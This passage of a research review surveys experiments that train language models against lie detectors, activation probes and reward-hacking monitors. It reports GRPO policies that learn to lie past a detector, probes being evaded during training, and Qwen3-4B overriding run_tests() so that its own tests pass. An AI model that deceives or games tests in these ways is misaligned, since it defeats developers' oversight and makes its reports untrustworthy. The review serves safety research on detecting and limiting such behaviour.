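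Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training on the labels. One was GRPO, which needs a score for every answer the policy writes, so they first trained a reward model on the labelled pairs. The policy then wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned from their scores. This is *on-policy* training, meaning the policy learns from its own current output. If it writes a new kind of lie that the reward model scores highly, it will write more lies of that kind.

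The other method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), has no separate reward model. For each pair it lowers the loss

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ converts any number into a probability. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the reference model. This is *off-policy* training, because other models wrote all the answers beforehand. The policy might invent a new kind of lie, but nothing would ever score it.

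The two methods gave very different results. With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped to over 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell low enough. The paper puts the threshold at about 60%, 70% or 75% in different places, partly because it depends on the reward model. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave examined three of the policies more closely:

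| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Pairs in which raters preferred the lie | Policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The third column is calculated from the formula for the raters' choices. The DPO policy lied somewhat less often than raters preferred lies. The second GRPO policy lied in nearly every answer, even though raters preferred the truth in most pairs. Cundy and Gleave conclude that DPO learns how often raters prefer lies overall but may be largely unable to learn which lies fool the detector.

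The original Llama model already lied in 22% of its answers, so "under 25%" is less impressive than it sounds. In many of the original model's lies, the background told the assistant that someone was forcing it to lie, or the lie was harmless. DPO mostly avoided making the model lie more when some of the labels rewarded lying.

The gap between the methods is consistent with the argument that training reinforces whatever the policy samples. Cundy and Gleave used the same pairs for both methods and attributed the gap mainly to GRPO's greater freedom to explore. That is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways. For example, only GRPO passes the labels through a separate reward model, which can make mistakes, such as giving high scores to answers unlike any in the data. Running DPO on answers freshly sampled from the policy would help separate the two explanations.

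### Detector accuracy and the KL penalty

A more accurate detector reduces the expected reward for lying and leaves fewer undetected lies in the data. The reward model therefore has fewer examples from which to learn what those lies have in common.

To see how much this matters, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model directly on the three reward values instead of on the raters' noisy choices. It was better at identifying undetected lies, and GRPO needed a detector with a true positive rate of about 75%, rather than 60%, to produce an honest policy. When the detector caught 88% of lies, this reward model identified about 35% of the undetected ones, and the policy lied about a quarter of the time. When the detector caught 70%, the reward model identified about 55% of the undetected lies, and the policy lied about 90% of the time.

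Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest improvement in the reward model fully explains the large jump in lying. Part of the explanation may be that the policy tends to lie either almost always or almost never. Once it finds a kind of lie that goes undetected more than two thirds of the time, using that lie everywhere increases its reward.

This detector caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of honest answers, and about 91% when it flagged 1%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of honest answers. Every flagged answer goes to an expensive reviewer, so developers who want to save money will set a strict threshold that flags few answers. Training with GRPO at such thresholds produced models that lied.

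The weight of the KL penalty, β, affected deception most when the detector was weak. At a true positive rate of about 68%, deception approached zero as Cundy and Gleave increased β, but about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05. At 91%, β had much less effect. With DPO, β made no significant difference, and at a similar true positive rate deception stayed below 10% even when β was tiny.

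The closed form for the best policy shows why small changes in β can matter. If one answer earns one point more than another, the best policy multiplies its relative odds by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and about 485 million at β = 0.05. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's answers is a lie that fools the detector and earns one point more than the other answers. Such lies would make up only about 2% of the best policy's answers at β = 0.1, but nearly all of them at β = 0.05. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and a learned reward model won't separate the answers by exactly one point. The calculation also shows that the penalty helps only if the reference model is honest.

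### Evasion that a lower threshold can catch

The GRPO policy that lied in 93% of its answers had learned to keep almost all of its detector scores below the threshold used for labelling, but many were still much higher than the scores of honest answers. Cundy and Gleave conclude that a lower threshold could catch many of these lies but would also produce more false positives.

The number of honest answers that a lower threshold would wrongly flag depends on how often the policy lies. If the lower threshold had a false positive rate of 25%, it would wrongly flag about 2 of every 100 answers from this policy, because only 7 are honest. It would wrongly flag about 21 of every 100 answers from the DPO policy, which also had raised scores but answered honestly 85 times out of 100.

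Developers wouldn't know in advance which kind of policy they had, but they could compare the detector's scores for the policy's answers with its scores for answers they know to be honest, and investigate if they differed. In this experiment, that comparison would have given a warning even though the detector flagged almost nothing at its original threshold. It wouldn't help against a policy whose lies scored the same as honest answers.

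### What developers gain, and how far the results carry

The detector's advantage over random spot checks is largest when lies are rare. In one of Cundy and Gleave's calculations, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. A detector that catches 80% of lies with a false positive rate of 5% would require 18,000 careful reviews, including those needed to train it. Ordinary lying would then earn an average reward of −0.4. The same number of reviews assigned at random would catch only 15% of lies, and lying would earn about 1.5, which is more than telling the truth would earn. In the main experiment, where half the answers were lies, random reviews would also have made ordinary lying earn less than telling the truth.

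Developers could save far more by accepting the detector's flags without review. At a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this would avoid 48,600 reviews in the main experiment. But without human review, a higher true positive rate isn't always safer. In preliminary tests with GRPO, most answers were honest when the detector caught between 80% and 90% of lies, but deception rose again between 90% and 100%, where the detector also punished many truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that these false positives give the reward model extra information about the detector.

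Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, preferring off-policy training, keeping a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model, and keeping another monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted. Some of this advice will be hard to put into practice. On-policy methods usually perform better, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of β, the weight on the KL penalty.

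Cundy and Gleave can show that these settings matter because they planted the incentive to lie and knew which answers were lies. Their exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other data, because they used one dataset, simulated the raters with a fixed rule, and drew the training and test examples from the same source. The dataset also has no measure of how useful an answer is, so the experiment can't show how much honesty reduces quality. They used GPT-4o to judge the policies' answers, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time, so small differences between low deception rates are hard to interpret.

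It's also unclear what would happen with larger models. Cundy and Gleave trained policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and found no clear trend. The detector's AUC rose from 0.981 on the smallest model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion weights, which should make undetected lies rarer. But a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn what those lies look like. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) study how the same method scales.

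The reward was the policies' only incentive to deceive. A model that already tended to mislead its developers might behave differently under the same labels, and this design can't show how.

### Toxicity: does the probe still work afterwards?

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector always used activations from the original Llama model, so most of their results concern what the policies wrote. In their toxicity experiments, Wehner and Fritz also tested whether probes still worked on the trained policy's activations. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, and asked it to respond to toxic online comments.

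Wehner and Fritz used probes either to label pairs of answers for DPO or as a penalty in the loss while the model learned to predict toxic comments, and tried each method with one probe and with ten. For comparison, they also ran DPO with labels from a text classifier, and text prediction with no probe. After training, they tested held-out probes and also trained new probes on the policy's activations:

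| Training | Toxic answers | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Text prediction, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Text prediction, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
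| Text prediction, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% or 23% of answers were toxic. DPO lowered this share with either kind of label, and the text classifier's labels worked slightly better, as Wehner and Fritz expected. Training the model to predict toxic comments made it more toxic, and the probe penalty prevented only a little of the increase.

In the DPO rows, surprisingly, the policy trained with the text classifier became harder to probe than the policies trained with probes, and even new probes reached an AUC of only 0.770. If this result holds up, excluding a probe from training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working, because ordinary training on outputs can also change the activations it reads. This weakens the case for keeping detectors out of training, though it doesn't show that training on them is safe.

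Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe uses to tell answers apart. It's not obvious why it would, since the probe scored the answers once, before training. The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts, so it doesn't directly reward the policy for keeping toxicity detectable. The classifier may instead have removed the most obvious toxic answers and left cases that are harder for any probe to recognise.

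Chance is another possible explanation. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three answers. In a separate test of ten probes in the loss, what appears to be the same setting gave 37% instead of 35%. With the probes used in turn, penalty weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in that test gave toxicity of 37%, 36%, 32% and 34%, so a much larger penalty made little difference.

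Adding the probe penalty to the loss lowered the training probe's AUC from 0.974 to 0.942, but a retrained probe reached 0.973. This suggests that the model evaded the training probe slightly and that retraining can undo the effect. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles of probes are largely unnecessary if developers can retrain. But retraining didn't restore accuracy after DPO with the text classifier, and after DPO with one probe, a retrained probe did no better than the held-out probes.

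A probe can also keep a high AUC while missing more of the toxic answers. AUC depends only on how the answers rank, so it doesn't change if training lowers every score equally, but more toxic answers then fall below a fixed threshold. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened when the probe was in the loss, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. As with the lie detector, developers who keep the old threshold could get a false sense of safety.

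Wehner and Fritz also say they can't tell whether DPO with a probe removed the toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the output. A probe that still works after training shows that the policy represents toxicity, but that could be because the policy is about to write something toxic or because it is avoiding doing so.

### Sycophancy, where labels run out

In an earlier study, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a probe to penalize sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They put the probe inside a reward model because training on human ratings can encourage flattery. They subtracted the probe's score, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward, and set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same prompt.

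Examples based only on matters of opinion would have trained the probe to penalise any agreement with the user, including agreement that the Earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added factual questions in which agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. The resulting probe was 94% accurate on test examples.

In one test of sycophancy, a model commented on poems, sometimes after being told that the user liked or disliked the poem. One model, Starling-LM, gave a more positive comment than it did without the user's opinion 70% of the time when the user liked the poem, but only 7% of the time when the user disliked it. These percentages would be similar for a model that ignored the user's opinion.

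Papadatos and Freedman then had another model, OpenChat-3.5, write up to 32 comments per poem and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments increased sycophancy with UltraRM's original reward but reduced it with the probe's penalty added. With a second reward model, choosing from more comments reduced sycophancy even with the original reward, and the penalty reduced it further.

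This shows that the combined reward can pick out less sycophantic answers. But the study is only weak evidence about using a probe in reinforcement learning, because no model's weights changed and the policy therefore had no chance to learn to evade the probe.

A later paper, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), uses probes to find where a model represents sycophancy. To reduce the sycophancy, it alters those activations while the model is running, without training against the probe. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) tests labelling more directly. It studies OLMo 3, an open model that became more sycophantic during DPO although nobody had planted sycophancy in its data.

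Most of the preferred answers in that data came from a large model and most of the rejected ones from a small model. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. Yet a language model that judged the answers one by one found sycophancy in under 1% of them, and found it more often in the rejected answers. Fel and colleagues think the policy learns sycophancy from the overall difference between the two models.

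When Fel and colleagues used a probe to remove 30,000 training pairs, sycophancy fell only slightly. The individual examples contain little for a detector to identify. Filtering the data and penalising individual answers did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything.

Fel and colleagues succeeded by penalizing how the model made its choices. DPO trains the policy to widen a margin between the preferred and rejected answers. They measured how much that margin depended on the direction in the activations that represents sycophancy, and added the square of this quantity to the loss. The policy could still represent sycophancy, but the loss increased when it used that representation to tell good answers from bad ones. In models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, the penalty kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved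 most of the improvement in other abilities.

Unlike a label, the penalty sends a gradient through the policy's activations. In the 7-billion-weight model, the AUC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly fitted linear probe still separated the test examples perfectly. In this case, the gentler methods did not affect the detector but barely changed the behaviour, and the method that did change it made the original detector slightly worse.

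## Experiments that reward what a model's internals indicate about truth

When a detector supplies the reward, it has to score whatever new answers the policy learns to write, rather than a fixed set.

Macijauskas (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind for a Cambridge master's thesis, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, using reward models built from probes that predict whether an answer to a yes-or-no question is correct. Reinforcement learning failed with GPT-2 XL, an older and weaker model, but made the Vicuna models more accurate on the target questions without harming their general language abilities. Goodfire's study of hallucinations, by Prasad and colleagues, gives the policy much more room to mislead a probe than yes-or-no answers do.

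### How the hallucination study works

A *hallucination* is a false or invented claim that a model presents as fact. Prasad and colleagues wanted to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to add a correction when warned about a hallucination in its answer. They used about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. In one answer, the model claimed that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, which it should have corrected to seven after a warning.

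The study uses four probes:

- The localization probe finds each stretch of text that makes a single checkable claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.
- The correction probe estimates whether a proposed correction fixes the error.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a proposed retraction withdraws the right claim.

The localization and classification probes together form a monitor, and the other two supply the reward.

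The labels for all four came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model. It extracted about 5 million claims from 77,000 answers by the untrained Gemma and checked each claim twice with a web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Gemini found 65% of the claims supported and 23% hallucinated, or about 15 hallucinated claims per answer.

Prasad and colleagues then told Gemma which claims were suspect and asked it to keep, correct or retract each one. It kept 39% of the hallucinations, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, and judged that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim. The researchers trained the reward probes to predict these grades from Gemma's activations. On validation data, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94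 and the other three each had an AUC of 0.88.

During training, the policy writes answers and the monitor flags claims it scores as at least 70% likely to be hallucinations. For each flagged claim, the policy generates 32 responses in a separate context. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes each response, so no gradient reaches the policy through its own activations.

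The reward depends on the probe's score and on how the original Gemma judges the text of each attempt. An illegible attempt gets −0.2, and one that is too vague gets 0 whatever the probe's score. Retractions are easier than corrections, so their reward is capped at about 0.65, compared with 0.95 for corrections, and an adjustable penalty keeps the policy from retracting too often. Training lasted 360 updates, each using 32,768 attempts.

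### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their method reduces hallucinations by 58%. This figure describes the trained policy with the monitor running, and with the reward probes choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Their full results make it possible to follow the number of hallucinations in an average answer:

| | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
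|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections and retractions inserted as the policy writes | 9.6 | another 35% |
| After counting the errors that these insertions resolve | 7.4 | another 13% |

Training rewarded only the responses to flagged claims, not the original answers, so the 10% reduction in the policy's own text is a by-product of the policy learning to correct itself.

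The 35% comes from how an inserted correction affects the text that follows. After correcting an error, the policy is less likely to build on that error and may become more careful in general. It also makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64.

The last 13% is a net figure. Per answer, the insertions resolve about 3.1 of the remaining hallucinations but wrongly correct or withdraw about 0.9 true claims. A resolved hallucination stays in the answer, followed by the correction or retraction.

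Much of this reduction doesn't require training. With the same monitor and one attempt per flagged claim, the untrained model's hallucinations fell by about 31%, of which 26 points came from the effect on later text. The trained policy without the monitor reduced hallucinations by only 10%. Using both reduced them by 57%, and choosing the best of 32 attempts added about one more point. The monitor alone therefore helps more than training alone, but combining them helps more than the sum of their separate effects, because training makes the policy much better at responding when the monitor flags something.

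The next table shows how often, according to Gemini, the model successfully dealt with a hallucination that the monitor caught. The figures are rounded averages over three random seeds, with nothing inserted into the answers.

| | Corrected | Properly retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| Untrained, best of 256 by Gemma's own written ratings | 6% | 16% | 22% |
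| Untrained, best of 256 by the reward probes | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Trained, one attempt | 17% | 36% | 52% |
| Trained, best of 32 by the reward probes | 23% | 32% | 55% |

Using the probes to select among 256 finished outputs doubled the untrained model's success rate, while using them as a training reward tripled it with only one attempt from the trained model.

The gain would also have been hard to get from the labels alone. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma directly on the correction probe's training data, and the share of hallucinations Gemma corrected rose by only two to four percentage points.

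### Whether the probes still worked

The reward didn't include the monitor's scores, so the monitor is a partial check on what training did to the policy's internals. With no corrections inserted, it caught 62% of the untrained model's hallucinations. When it read the trained policy's own activations, it caught 61%, and 88% of its flags were correct, so there's no sign that the policy learned to hide hallucinations. With corrections inserted, it caught about 62% before training but 56% afterwards. This drop may be because the remaining errors are harder to detect, or because the inserted text produces unusual activations.

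Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes selected equally good attempts when applied to the trained policy instead of the frozen copy. The success rates were 55.3% and 55.5%. The main text describes a test with one random seed, but the full results list three. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the policy could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations.

That conclusion is plausible for this training run, but the test is narrow. It compares how the probes rank attempts, so it would miss a change that raised every score equally. If the policy had learned to write text that the probes overrate, both readings could be too high. Gemini's grades also improved during training, which is some evidence against this. However, the reward probes were trained to imitate Gemini, so training may have rewarded Gemini's mistakes and the evaluation may have counted them as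 successes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to look for such problems.

The clearest side effect was that the trained policy almost never kept a true claim the monitor had wrongly flagged, because the reward rules gave no credit for keeping a claim. It kept such claims about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 37% for the untrained model. In about 3% of answers with insertions, a mistaken correction near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer, the policy wrote that it was unfamiliar with the real court case it had been asked about, then repeatedly retracted what it wrote about the case.

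Apart from this, Prasad and colleagues found little damage. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, while the score on the tenth, the general-knowledge test MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Without insertions, the policy made as many claims per answer as before, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time.

The financial case for using probes is strong but slightly overstated. Computing their rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800, while the web searches alone would have cost about $344,000 if Gemini had graded every attempt. The $3,800 excludes the one-off cost of the labels, which would be roughly $60,000 at the same price per search request. That covers checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions. Even with the labels included, the probes cost less than a fifth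 as much as Gemini's searches would have.

### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, got the opposite result. Their report carries less weight than a full research paper because it is a project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course, done on a small budget with two small models, and they used the probe as a reward only on the smaller one. But it has one big advantage over the hallucination study, which is that a program can check every answer exactly, because the task is the number puzzle Countdown.

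The starting model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights and had already been fine-tuned on worked Countdown solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the exact checker raised its accuracy from about 29% to 55%. It also made correctness easier to read from the activations. A linear probe applied at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer, had an AUC of about 0.91 before training and 0.98 afterwards.

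Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the checker with the probe's estimate that the answer would be correct. They did this once starting from the model that had already learned from the checker, and once from the earlier model:

| Starting model | Probe's score, start → end | Checker's score, start → end | Accuracy of first answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training with the checker | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55% → 24% |
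| Before training with the checker | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29% → 7% |

The 25-point loss highlighted in the report is the drop in the checker's score from 0.57 to 0.32. The checker gives 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, so its score isn't quite the same as accuracy, which fell by 31 points.

In the first run, the probe's score and the checker's score stayed close for about 30 of the 100 updates and then diverged, so an inspection before that point would have found little wrong. In the second run, they diverged almost immediately. By the end of both runs, the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the probe scored as almost certainly correct. Yeung and Ramaswamy think the probe had relied partly on features that were merely correlated with correct answers in its training data.

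The same probe worked well for selecting answers. Using it to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the problems on which the probe's confidence was highest, 98% of its answers were correct.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried giving the probe a smaller role in training. In one run, they multiplied the checker's score by the probe's, so a wrong answer could receive at most 0.1, however highly the probe scored it. In another, the policy made eight attempts at each problem, and only the four that the probe scored highest counted towards training. The checker still supplied the reward. Neither run collapsed. First-answer accuracy was 2.8 and 1.5 points higher, respectively, than with the checker alone, but neither difference was statistically significant when they analysed one attempt per problem.

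Finally, they propose using the probe only as a baseline, the number that training subtracts from each attempt's reward. For attempt i in a group of G, the advantage would be

A_i = r_i − (1/(G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} v_j

where r_i is the checker's reward and v_j is the probe's score for another attempt. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on attempt i, so its expected contribution to the gradient is zero, for the same reason that a uniform bonus has no expected effect. The policy would gain nothing by misleading the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this but never ran the experiment, so there is no evidence that it helps.

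### What could explain the opposite results

The two studies differ in so many ways that no single difference can take the blame:

| | Correcting hallucinations | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 billion weights | 0.5 billion weights |
| Probe's AUC before training | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| What the probe reads | The whole correction or retraction | The end of the reasoning, before the answer |
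| Copy that supplies the activations | The original model throughout | Reloaded from the latest checkpoint each round |
| Other parts of the reward | Checks on the text, caps and a penalty on retractions | None |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Training | 360 updates of 32,768 attempts | 100 updates with a batch size of 128 |

Some explanations for the failure can be ruled out. The probe that failed had the higher AUC of the two, so accuracy before training doesn't predict how well a probe will work as a reward. The policy in the first Countdown run also had plenty of honest success to reinforce. It began by solving more than half the problems, while the untrained Gemma dealt properly with only 17% of the hallucinations the monitor caught. Neither study sent a gradient through its probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to the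 policy's "gradient access" to the probe, but the probe supplied only a number, so the collapse happened with the output term of the gradient alone.

How much of the response the probe reads is a stronger candidate. A language model's activations at a given point depend only on the text up to that point. The Countdown probe read them before the model had written its answer, so two attempts with the same reasoning earned the same reward even if one answer was right and the other wrong. The reward therefore did not directly favour writing the correct answer. The reward probes in the hallucination study, by contrast, read the whole response they scored.

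The probes' training examples may also matter. The correction probe learned from about 490,000 attempted corrections, 73% of which had failed to fix the error. Since the failures also looked like corrections, the probe had to learn some other feature that distinguished the successful ones. Yeung and Ramaswamy say their probe had no such contrasting examples, and suggest training future probes on correct and incorrect solutions written in the same style.

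The additional checks on the text probably helped too, because they blocked some easy ways of raising the score. The Countdown runs had no similar checks. The run that multiplied the probe's score by the checker's supports this idea, but the exact checker is a far better safeguard than Gemma's judgement of whether a correction is legible and specific.

The KL penalty also constrained the Countdown policy much less. By the end of the first run, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model was 0.37. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty was 0.00037, which is negligible beside the half a point the policy had gained from the probe.

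The effect of the reloaded copy is harder to judge. Because that copy changes with the policy, the same text can score differently from round to round, and some of the rise may have come from changes inside the model. Yeung and Ramaswamy looked for such changes by adding the probe's direction to the activations. Before training on the probe, this affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. After training, adding the probe's direction at one of three strengths gave accuracy 8 points higher than adding a random direction. They conclude that training had given the direction a causal role, but with 97 test cases, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

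Nobody has run the comparison that would separate these explanations. It would keep the model, task and probe the same and change only whether the probe reads the original model, the latest checkpoint or the policy itself. Further runs could move the probe to the end of the answer and add checks on the text. Countdown would suit this work because its exact checker reveals any evasion. It would also be cheap, since the two failed runs and their evaluations cost about $185.

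The hallucination study includes no run in which the reward probes read the policy's own activations during training, and no run without the checks on the text. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the policy might learn to evade the probes with longer training.

### Confidence as a reward

A probe trained on outside labels gives the training process information about which answers are right. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses no such information and instead rewards a model for its own confidence.

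A small example shows how this could help, and why the gains might stop. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each problem and gives its favourite 60% of the time. The favourite is right on 70% of problems, and the other answer is right on the rest. The model's accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. If the reward is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gives, the reward is 0.6 for the favourite and 0.4 for the other answer. The favourite's reward is above the average of 0.52, so training reinforces the favourite on every problem, whether or not it's right. Eventually the model always gives its favourite, and accuracy stops rising at 70%.

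This is a real improvement, obtained without outside labels. But the model is now completely confident on all the problems, including the 30% it gets wrong. Its confidence no longer indicates which answers are correct, so it can't be used to improve the model further or to check its answers. The result also depends on how often the model's favourite answer is right at the start. If it were right on only 40% of problems, accuracy would fall from 48% to 40%.

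Asking a model to rate its own work has a similar weakness. In an earlier version of the hallucination study, Prasad and colleagues trained a policy on Gemma's written ratings of its corrections instead of the probes' scores. The policy hallucinated more, which they attribute to Gemma's written ratings not reliably separating good corrections from bad ones. The probes did better with the same model's activations because they were trained on Gemini's labels.

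### Rewarding faithful explanations

A model can also be truthful or untruthful about itself. Its explanation of an answer is *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to that answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used a measure of faithfulness as a reward. The measure relies on an experiment that requires running the model but not access to its activations.

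In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then change the sentence to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model now answers that Jordan wants to take the credit, the added word must have changed its decision, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward is

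r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A policy that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would therefore earn 0.5 on average.

They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion weights, using either inserted words or hints about what a user believes. They measured success by the correlation between I and M, which started near zero. With inserted words, it rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. With hints, it rose to 0.66 and 0.61. If a model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.66 means that its explanations are right about the insertion 83% of the time. The paper also reports 0.66 and 0.61 for a separate experiment with hints, in which the models learned by ordinary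 fine-tuning to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one pair may be a mistake.

In that separate experiment, models that had learned to predict the effect of an insertion still failed to mention it when they explained their answers, even though they could recognise the influence when asked about it directly.

The skill learned with reinforcement learning carried over to other sets of questions but hardly at all between inserted words and hints, where the best correlation was 0.18, for Llama. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues interpret this as a way to avoid mentioning something irrelevant. Shorter explanations may score better on this measure while giving people less information.

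The larger problem is that Cheah and colleagues determined only once, before training, which insertions mattered, and didn't update these labels as the policy changed. A word that changed the original model's answer may have no effect on the trained model's, in which case the reward would favour an explanation that is no longer true. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the original model's decisions or the trained model's. If it used the original's, the high correlations don't show that the trained models describe their own decisions accurately.

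Cheah and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on the current policy at every step. This would keep the labels up to date, but it would also give the policy a second way to earn the reward. Instead of learning to describe what influences its answers, it could change which insertions influence them until its explanations were correct.

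## Experiments that penalise reward hacking found in activations

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda have tested penalties for reward hacking in a coding environment they first published in December 2025. They then used it for a much larger study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, and published the full version in November 2026.

The environment implements the tampering example. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, attempts medium and hard programming problems without writing out any reasoning first. Its code earns 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If the model's code defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one, and the model can earn the 3 points by passing its own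 tests. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's tests but fails the real ones.

In each of the 200-step December runs, the model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps. Afterwards it hacked in 79% of its evaluation answers, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still replaced the tests. The evaluation gave the function different names, so the model hadn't just memorised one name. An independent user has since reproduced the behaviour.

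### Penalising or removing flagged attempts

The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor, which was either a probe or a language model that reads the answers. A *penalty* subtracts 3 points from a flagged attempt's reward, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. *Screening* removes flagged attempts from the update, so they don't affect the group's average or change the weights.

Suppose a monitor makes random errors in 10% of cases. With the penalty, a hack earns 0.5 points nine times out of ten and 3.5 points otherwise, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns

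0.5 + 3p − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3p

where p is the chance of solving the problem. Hacking therefore pays better whenever p is below 20%, which was roughly the model's average success rate on the training problems at the start. With a penalty of 4 points, a hack would earn −0.1 on average and honest work would always pay better, although each false positive would also cost more. With screening, a flagged hack earns nothing and loses nothing, and a missed one earns the full 3.5.

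In December the researchers trained three models for each combination of monitor and method:

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check against the real tests | 100% | About 0% of answers were hacks | 0.9% of answers were hacks |
| Linear probe | 80% (penalty runs) | 0% of answers were hacks | One run of three learned to hack |
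| Claude Haiku 4.5, reading the code | About 50% | No run hacked in more than 20% of answers | Two runs of three learned to hack |

Models trained with the exact check solved at least as many problems as a model trained without the loophole. The language model's false positives hurt coding ability much more than the probe's did. At equal accuracy, screening left coding ability about 2 points higher than the penalty did.

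The probe also did better than an exact check with 10% random errors, which let one of three penalty runs learn to hack. With three runs per condition, this is a difference of only one run. The researchers suggested that the probe might be detecting precursors of hacking. The monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training in the runs that learned to hack, but barely fell or rose slightly in the others.

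### More runs and a less informed probe

The researchers had trained the December probe on examples of the same hack, which they got by first letting other models learn it. A developer who doesn't know about a loophole has no such examples, so for the November study Wong and colleagues trained their main probe on deception and sycophancy in unrelated text. This probe was much weaker, and caught 51% of the hacks in test data while flagging about 10% of honest answers. They also doubled the length of training to 400 steps and ran each condition ten times.

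This time most runs learned to hack despite the penalty, whether the monitor was the probe or Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model. Policies trained against the probe ended up slightly worse at programming than before training, and those trained against the language model improved only slightly.

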